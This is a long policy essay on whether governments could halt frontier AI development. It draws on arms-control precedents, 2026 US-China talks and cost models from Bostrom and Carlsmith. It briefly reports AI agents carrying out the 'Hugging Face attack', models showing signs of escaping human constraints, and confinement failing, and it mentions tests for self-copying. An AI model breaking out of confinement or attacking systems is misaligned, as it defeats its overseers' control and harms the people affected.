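This is a worrying precedent for AI because the United States is ahead of China. There is also less reason to expect the AI race to level off. Once a superpower could retaliate after any attack, it gained little from extra missiles, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

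Satellites could count missile silos, so the early arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did not need inspectors. But the 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not limit warheads, and both countries put several on each missile. A cap on chips could similarly push developers to put more effort into improving algorithms. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* is more hopeful, arguing that the talks behind the freeze did little to reduce arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did.

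Both sides had mixed motives, which probably helped. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. People who fear extinction and people who fear a Chinese victory could likewise support the same halt.

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but it did not leave that treaty until 2019. The think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. A five-year delay was tolerable when the violation involved a few missiles,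 but a similar delay over secret AI training could give the cheater time to build superintelligence first.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

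### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), it has no formal way to verify compliance. The United States found it easy to sign because it had already ended its own programme in 1969, partly because biological weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal.

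The Soviet Union signed too, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. No senior scientist from the programme defected until 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

This is discouraging evidence about whistleblowers. A project this large would have come to light almost immediately if each person involved had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, as assumed earlier. Fear and isolation can evidently keep a very large project secret for years.

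Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought the measures would not detect cheating well enough. Small AI experiments pose a similar problem, since they are easy to hide and closely resemble legitimate work.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI look alike and both are so widespread that inspectors would see many unrelated secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose standards would make military systems recognisable. Such a cartel might calm an arms race, but it would not stop a civilian company from building superintelligence. A halt to all large training runs would avoid part of the inspection problem. Inspectors would not have to distinguish military training from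 civilian training if both were illegal, though they would still have to protect secrets.

### Recombinant DNA, cloning and gene-edited babies

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, while continuing to forbid the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen. There were some breaches, such as in 1977, when a team at the University of California used a piece of DNA in insulin research before the institutes had certified it.

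The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA research before the 1975 Asilomar conference lost little by waiting a few months, even though the technology was extremely valuable. Their field was small, and scientists who ignored the rules could lose their funding. AI companies raise their own money and stand to lose far more by waiting, which helps explain why none paused after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Asilomar is a better precedent for a short pause among researchers who trust each other than for a long halt by rival companies.

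Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning in humans. The United States has no federal ban, and the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, yet nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby. Cloning is unsafe, most people find it repugnant, and it offers governments no quick advantage.

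Similar norms did not prevent the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from editing the genes of human embryos. The experiment became public in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. The punishment may deter others, but a norm that one laboratory can break is a weak safeguard if the first violation could be catastrophic.

### The Montreal Protocol

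The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Fairly few companies made these chemicals. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits while it was developing substitutes.

Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and later could not sell to them either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying would cost a country 10 and losing all its trade in these goods would cost 30. The country would do better to stay out while members accounted for less than a third of that trade, and to join once they accounted for more. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply and money to help them switch.

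Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Some factories cheated, however. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again.

Trade penalties could work in a similar way for AI, because most countries have to import advanced chips. But a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance has no substitute for it, while refrigerator makers had good substitutes for CFCs. Secret AI training would also be harder to detect than secret CFC production, because it releases no telltale gas that air monitoring could pick up.

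### Is valuable technology inevitable?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that a technology's value does not guarantee that somebody will build it, and lists many valuable technologies that people have slowed over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

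Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. If a superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, they have no real incentive to build it, although they might still do so by mistake.

The main reply is that none of these technologies promised as much economic and military advantage at once as AI does. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to offer both. Vaccines lack the military advantage, and biological weapons the economic one. Nuclear technology comes closest to offering both. It supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, yet governments have still found it hard to control.

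Grace's examples refute the idea that restraint is impossible, but most of them show delay or uneven adoption rather than a worldwide halt. France, for example, relied heavily on nuclear power while other countries hesitated. The argument that a lethal superintelligence is worthless is stronger, but it persuades only people who believe the danger is real.

### What separates success from failure

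| Case | Value of breaking the limit | Could others see a breach? | Who could do it | How long the limits held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Very high | With difficulty | The United States, and soon the Soviet Union and Britain | They never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | High for some states | Often, because bombs need rare materials | Dozens of industrial countries | Since 1970, with a few violations |
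| Missile limits | High at first, then lower | Easily, by satellite | Two superpowers | From 1972 to 2026, with gaps |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for nuclear powers | Rarely | Many countries | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Recombinant DNA | High, but delay cost little | Usually, within a small field | A limited number of laboratories | Seven months, then a few years of strict rules |
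| Human cloning | Low for governments | Perhaps only after a birth | Many laboratories, in principle | Since the late 1990s |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Moderate, and falling with substitutes | Yes, by measuring the air | A small number of producers | Since 1989 |

The limits lasted longest where there was little to gain from breaking them or where others could see a violation in time to respond. Having few producers also helped, but the Baruch Plan failed despite this. Frontier AI has few producers, and its largest data centres are visible. But its value is closer to that of the atomic bomb in 1946, and research on better methods is about as hard to inspect as biology.

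These conditions may get worse. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that nuclear-style controls may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, while rules like those for genetic engineering may better suit AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. As training gets cheaper, frontier AI will move from the first group towards the second. With genetic engineering, governments have relied much more on norms than they have with nuclear weapons, and have faced less determined rivals.

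Seven cases cannot establish which condition matters most. Even four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. The cases are also famous, and a list of failures could be just as long. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Verified agreements are a particularly narrow sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen in the nuclear field since the Second World War, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control.

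## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree

An AI agreement would depend on what each government thinks it would gain, as the Baruch Plan did. The United States and China matter most. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and set up a dialogue on AI, but they have announced no limits on what developers may train. Xi says AI must stay under human control, while Trump opposes international rules for it.

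### The American lead

The usual American argument against a limit is that the United States is ahead and should stay there. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports Trump's view that beating China is what matters most in the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a more defensive argument, that a technological lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

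This is a good argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against a limit on both countries, because Chinese developers would have to stop too. An American government that rejects a mutual limit must believe that China would cheat undetected, that the danger is small, or that keeping its lead is worth more than the added safety. Trump's remarks fit the last belief best. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

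Trump's government has mostly acted in line with his words. At the United Nations that month, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue with other countries must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Within a week of hosting Xi in Washington, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). The stricter American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met again in Shenzhen.

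Trump is not keen on new rules at home either. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes him as saying he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors usually act only after someone has broken a law, and no federal law forbids building superintelligence. But the administration does restrict AI when it sees a threat to national security. In June, its order led Anthropic to suspend two models within a day. The administration seems to object more to sharing control over restrictions than to the restrictions themselves.

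Some reports suggest that Washington wants a two-year lead before it negotiates, but this is not clearly settled policy. Bessent set no such condition in the November remarks that Reuters reported, and American and Chinese officials had already begun to talk.

Waiting for such a lead would also be dangerous. Suppose the United States starts six months ahead, roughly MIRI's estimate for 2025, and its developers advance one and a half times as fast as China's. The lead would grow by half a month every month, so it would take three years to reach two years. In that time, American developers would make as much progress as Chinese developers make in four and a half years. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030, as Larsen expects, the negotiations would start just before somebody could build it.

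### What a new Congress could change

Control of Congress changes in January 2027, after midterm elections that went badly for Trump. This could help the members who want a stop or stricter rules, including Sanders, Casar and the Republican Hawley. The majority party chooses committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote. It could hold hearings on recursive self-improvement, call company executives as witnesses and fund research on verification.

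But the new majority may not want a stop. Trump could also veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Congress cannot make a president negotiate. If Trump or a successor reached a deal, a formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 voted. A president could instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as Nixon did with the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. That route is easier, though a later president might abandon the agreement. China would have to consider this risk before giving up anything that takes years to rebuild.

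### China's interests and official policy

Whether a limit would suit China depends on how governments set it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers will soon be able to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, and Chinese developers, who have fewer chips, with 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁶ would not restrict China at first and would remove the American advantage in scale. A cap of 10²⁴, like MIRI's, would keep both countries from training models as large as they could. A freeze that let each country keep only the models it already had would leave China behind. The Chinese government could therefore support a cap of 10²⁶ for purely competitive reasons, so Americans have some reason to be suspicious when Chinese officials call for restraint.

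Chips will probably remain China's main weakness for a while. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought that supply was probably many years behind. China's government would have more reason to accept a cap soon if it shared this estimate than if it expected to catch up.

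China has a reason to resist an agreement that forbids releasing the weights of powerful models. Open weights let Chinese companies win users abroad without running every model themselves, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Chinese companies would lose this advantage under such an agreement, while American companies that keep their weights private would lose much less.

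China's official measures so far regulate AI without capping it. ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training as well as release, which would go further than the American state laws. Their effect will depend on what they require and whether a developer that fails them has to stop.

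The commerce ministry's draft export controls, published on 16 October, cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer access to it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licensing (AsiaOne, 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance (ChinaTalk, 2026, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*).

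The ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. They would also help China keep valuable technology from its rivals, much as American controls do for the United States. They would not stop a company in Hangzhou from training a stronger model for use in China. Still, officials who license exports of frontier models and clusters have to learn who has them, and they would need the same knowledge to enforce a cap.

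### Whether Chinese warnings are sincere

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

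An essay in *Qiushi* carries much more weight than an ordinary opinion piece because the party uses the journal to explain its thinking to officials, but it is not a law or a negotiating offer. Academic commentary carries less weight. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) published an article calling the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", but this is a scholar's assessment and does not commit the government to anything.

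Sceptics can point out that a country in second place gains if its warnings persuade the leader to slow down. They can also point to Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence, which the Chinese government has not stopped. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the United States and China.

There are reasonable grounds for taking the Chinese warnings seriously. The *Qiushi* essay appeared in a Chinese journal for party officials, which would be an odd place to publish a message meant to fool Washington. The Communist Party also has an obvious interest in preventing anything it cannot control, including an AI. And a government can fear losing control of AI while hoping its own companies win, as many American officials and executives evidently do.

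The warnings alone cannot settle the dispute, because an insincere government would issue them too. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China would keep an agreement. If a sincere government would publish such warnings 90% of the time and an insincere one 70% of the time, the warnings should raise the official's estimate only to 56%. An offer to let inspectors into Alibaba's data centres would be much stronger evidence. If a sincere government would make that offer 60% of the time and an insincere one 10% of the time, the offer should raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

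American statements should also be judged against American actions. Chinese officials have heard American executives ask for a slowdown while those executives' companies trained stronger models and the US government tightened its controls on chip exports.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May produced little on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The leaders created a board to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* interprets that phrase as leaving advanced chips and AI "outside the room".

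Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States just before Xi's state visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

The White House then announced that the visit had produced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. As with the White House accord, the dialogue's name overstates its content. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the talks as a dialogue on artificial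 intelligence.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But the White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz says it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what must happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

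The Hugging Face attack shows how late an alert might come. Even if OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it traced the break-in to its agents, and the US government had told China within the hour, the alert would have arrived a week after the agents' last messages. That would have been too late to stop the attack, though it could have helped Chinese companies look for similar behaviour in their own models.

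Bessent said in his New York speech that the two sides expected to use the November exchange to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the exchange took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it as set for that month in a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. When Bessent spoke about the Shenzhen summit on his return, he reported a different AI result.

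That result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a missile defence system that fires without waiting for an officer would violate the first of Bessent's conditions and perhaps not the second, because its firing may not count as a major action. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

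BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety. This may be the same understanding under another name, and it is safer to assume so because no text has been published.

The table shows how far each step is from a limit on development.

| Step | What it provides | What a limit would still need |
|---|---|---|
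| Dialogue (September) | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | A specific limit and a duty to keep it |
| Incident channel (September) | Warnings about serious incidents | A definition of an incident, a duty to report it and a rule that work then stops |
| Exchange of testing practices (expected in November) | Knowledge of how the other side tests its models | A common standard and a duty to hold back models that fail it |
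| Military understanding (November) | Human involvement in major military actions | Rules on building AI, since this one covers only its use |

Exchanging testing practices would come closest to a conditional stop, which requires both countries to recognise the same danger. That is hard if they test for it differently. If American evaluators found that a model could copy itself to other computers, Chinese evaluators would have to be able to repeat the test before their government acted on the result. Sharing methods would let them repeat it, although neither government has promised to act.

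CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. That assessment seems fair, and the groups also let officials who might one day negotiate a limit get to know each other. The danger is that both leaders present the talks as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

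### The United Nations, the 22 countries and the Paris Call

Other governments have asked for more. The UN General Assembly opened in September 2026 with AI as its main subject, as Aguirre describes. On 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face attack. The same day, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway issued a declaration calling for AI to remain under human control.

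Almost any government could sign such a declaration. Xi uses nearly the same words, and developers who are building superintelligence also say they intend to control it. The wording would restrict development only if someone had to show that a system could be controlled before building it. The declaration is better evidence of concern outside the two superpowers, and its 22 signatories could form the core of a group that asks for a firmer commitment.

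On 22 September António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to world leaders. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The heads of competing companies rarely ask the council for common rules. But testing and disclosure rules would still let the companies keep training models, and the United States and China can each veto any binding resolution.

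The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The words "where appropriate" let a company exempt its most secret model from testing.

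The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier, so they probably do not object to outside scrutiny itself. They may prefer to make promises to their own government.

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A year is short but could be enough. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol between December 1986 and September 1987, but they had already signed a general convention on the ozone layer, and the United States was pressing for limits. The American government now opposes global rules on AI, and because Guterres's term ends on 31 December, his successor will have to persuade it.

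Even without the United States and China, a UN framework could still define an AI incident or set common tests, which the two countries could adopt later instead of having to invent them in a crisis. The framework would do much less to slow frontier training, because nearly all such training takes place in countries that could ignore it.

### What might move Washington and Beijing

Analysts disagree most sharply about whether pressure on China would speed up or delay a deal. Chip controls would bring a deal closer if Salib is right about the threat of throttling, but would postpone it if serious talks must wait for China to catch up, as *Before parity* argues.

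In 2026 China kept talking while the United States tightened its controls, but it has not offered to accept limits. The small number of H200 orders suggests that China is responding partly by building its own supply. Throttling would probably work better as part of an offer in which China got chips for permitted uses if both countries accepted inspections. Without such an offer, the threat mainly gives China a reason to stop depending on American chips.

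Kokotajlo would have Washington begin with serious domestic rules. These would give American negotiators something to offer, since China has little reason to accept limits that American companies do not face. Abiri likewise argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. But he thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way.

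A narrower American lead could also make a mutual limit more attractive. A president who expected China to catch up within months would have less to lose from a limit, although the same president might decide to race harder instead. As in the stag hunt described earlier, the choice would depend on whether the president believed that China would also stop, and inspections could provide a reason to believe this that a narrower lead alone could not.

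A disaster might persuade both governments to agree, but the July attack is only weak evidence that one would. Within three months the attack had helped bring about the White House accord and the UN panel's warning, and the two governments had agreed to exchange alerts, but none of these measures slows training. A worse incident might produce stronger measures, or it might lead each government to blame the other, particularly if nobody could tell whose model had caused it.

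Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on what counts as an AI incident or set a date for comparing safety tests without either country giving up any lead it has. If they cannot agree even on these steps, a limit on training is unlikely while both remain in office.

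## What a stop could cost, and how it would end

Even a stop that governments agreed on and enforced could do more harm than good. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports restraint but sets out several ways it could backfire in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, and for most of the cases he considers, his answer is a few years or less.

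### Delayed benefits

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that with it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33%.

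A second model allows for waiting while research makes AI safer. The best time to wait, t, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. The table shows some results from this formula.

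| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short when research quickly reduces the risk. It is often short when research is very slow too, because waiting then achieves little. Going ahead can be the best choice even when the danger is great. If the risk falls 10% a year, waiting is never best once the chance of killing everyone is below about 19%.

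Bostrom adds that people should wait longer for superintelligence if they care less about the distant future, or if they would not risk their current life for a chance at a very long one. He argues for a shorter wait if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, and says the old and the sick have the most reason to hurry.

Bostrom's most detailed model assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of AGI to study. In this model, a pause of months or a few years at that point is often worthwhile, but in some cases it is better to get there faster than developers otherwise would. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models alone do not justify any particular policy.

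In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is partly fair, since the paper recommends acceleration in some scenarios, but it also recommends pausing later.

Bostrom's paper considers only people already alive and explicitly leaves future generations for other work, but Carlsmith thinks ignoring them here would be a glaring moral omission. Including future generations would not make every risk unacceptable. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of AI against other threats to humanity and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble. That is still far below the risks that are often acceptable in Bostrom's model.

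Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. A rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, implies 200 million deaths a year, but the real number is about 60 million, or 0.75% of the population. Using the lower rate lengthens the recommended wait for a 20% risk that falls 10% a year from 8 months to about 11 years. The lower rate is too low for a delay of several decades, because today's population would age, but it is much more accurate for the first few years.

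Carlsmith therefore uses a simpler test. During each year of delay, 0.75% of people die, and there is perhaps a 0.1% chance that some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation. So a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on how much weight future generations get. For example, if a year of research cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%, it would save 160 million of today's people on average, while superintelligence might have prevented at most 60 million deaths in that year.

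This is a good argument for a delay of a few years if the risk is high and research is making progress. It also counts against the position of some supporters of a stop, who would wait even if the risk were 1% or less. Removing a 1% risk entirely cannot justify ten years of delay, because the other threats to civilisation would add up to about 1% in that time.

Another reply is that people could have many of the benefits without superintelligence. Aguirre hopes that many of them could come from "tool AI", which lacks the combination of generality, autonomy and high capability that makes AI dangerous. Carlsmith expects that people would lose more of the benefits than this suggests. Bostrom adds that new treatments need long clinical trials before they save many lives, so better AI tools would probably not reduce the death rate quickly.

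### Ground lost to authoritarian states

Carlsmith thinks supporters of a stop have been too reluctant to admit that it could help dictatorships. Democracies might regulate their own companies while other countries did not. An international stop could also give lagging countries time to catch up, or require the leading country to share its methods. In the worst case, an authoritarian government could gain permanent military and economic dominance.

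The best reply, that a dictatorship gains nothing from a superintelligence it cannot control, assumes that control would fail. Anyone who thinks control might succeed has to compare the two dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% risk of losing control of AI and a 5% risk of authoritarian dominance, and that a stop would halve the first risk. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the stop is worthwhile if it keeps the risk of dominance below 15%.

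A country could avoid the problem by stopping only for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

### Concentrated power and surveillance

Carlsmith's greatest worry about a stop is that it could concentrate power. National regulation need not have this effect, because a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. But no neutral body has comparable authority over the United States and China. Governments might therefore put all development into one project, or one country might use military superiority to enforce the stop on everyone else. Whoever ran the project or enforced the stop would be very hard to remove from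 power.

Supporters can reply that a race could also give one company or government enormous power, and that a delay would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Carlsmith accepts this as a possibility and suggests dividing control of a stop among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and giving their powers an expiry date. These safeguards would help most in an agreement between rivals, because each can refuse to cooperate if the other abuses its position. They would help much less if one country imposed the stop by force.

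A stop also needs some surveillance, and the amount depends mainly on how long the stop lasts. Counting chips is fairly unintrusive, since few people own thousands of them. Ensuring that nobody anywhere is secretly developing better methods would require watching researchers. Carlsmith calls the apparatus needed for this "extremely scary", and Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could push the world towards totalitarianism.

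Governments could avoid the worst of this by controlling only chips and accepting a shorter stop. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's frozen capability in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. He thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of maintaining the stop for at least a few years.

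### The overhang

A stop could also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ended. People call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang. It would develop like this:

1. Governments forbid large training runs, but factories keep making chips, which companies buy to run existing models.
2. Researchers keep finding better training methods through small experiments.
3. The limits end, and developers can immediately use all the new chips and methods together.
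4. AI improves within months by as much as it would otherwise have improved over several years.

Bostrom fears this would be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would not have had the chance to learn from the models in between. In an extreme case, a stop might last until home computers could run dangerous AI, which nobody could then control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the chips available for training double and better methods triple what each chip can achieve. Developers' effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. The table shows how much this power could jump after a three-year stop, depending on what else governments limit. It assumes that restricting research would slow the gain from better methods to 1.5-fold a year.

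| What governments limit | Growth in chips | Growth from better methods | Jump when the stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 8× | 27× | 216× |
| Training and the number of chips | None | 27× | 27× |
| Training and research | 8× | 3.4× | 27× |
| Training, chips and research | None | 3.4× | 3.4× |

Without a stop, developers would also have reached 216 times their original computing power after three years, but in three sixfold steps. In this example, then, the stop never makes AI more capable on any date than it would otherwise have been. The drawback is that the change comes all at once.

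Capping chip production would prevent the hardware part of the overhang if the cap started with the stop and was low enough. Holding factories at their current output would not be enough. If the world has 20 million chips, each lasts five years and factories make 10 million a year, the stock will grow to 50 million. To keep it at 20 million, factories would have to make only 4 million a year. The cap would also have to limit computing power rather than just the number of chips, because companies could otherwise replace old chips with faster ones. Once the stop ended, the hardware would grow gradually, because companies would need time to make chips and build data centres.

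A chip cap cannot prevent the part of the overhang that comes from better methods, but governments could spread its effect over time by raising the training limit in steps. In the case in the table's second row, for example, they could let developers triple their effective computing power every six months, which would spread the jump over a year and a half. This works only if the stop ends as planned, because a major country that left the agreement could use its whole overhang at once.

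### What the time would be used for

Amodei objects to the idea of a 2023 pause because he thinks developers could not have used the extra time well. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

The 2023 open letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, and that developers work with policymakers to speed up the creation of regulators. None of this required more capable models. In 2022, Grace had argued that the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be a strong "probably", though without taking a firm view on whether to go ahead.

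Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of work. Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers would learn more from a year with today's models than from a year with GPT-4. But inspectors, laws and treaties take years to put in place, and governments would be better prepared for a stop now if they had begun in 2023. Stopping would also have been cheaper then, before companies had invested so much. However, Bostrom warns that people who think an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one they need.

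Bostrom takes Amodei's argument further. He expects the fastest safety progress in the first weeks or months after an AGI-capable system exists, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a long slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems. This assumes researchers can safely confine the system while they study it, but the Hugging Face attack showed that confinement can fail. Researchers would learn more from a more capable system, but it would also be more dangerous to keep in a laboratory.

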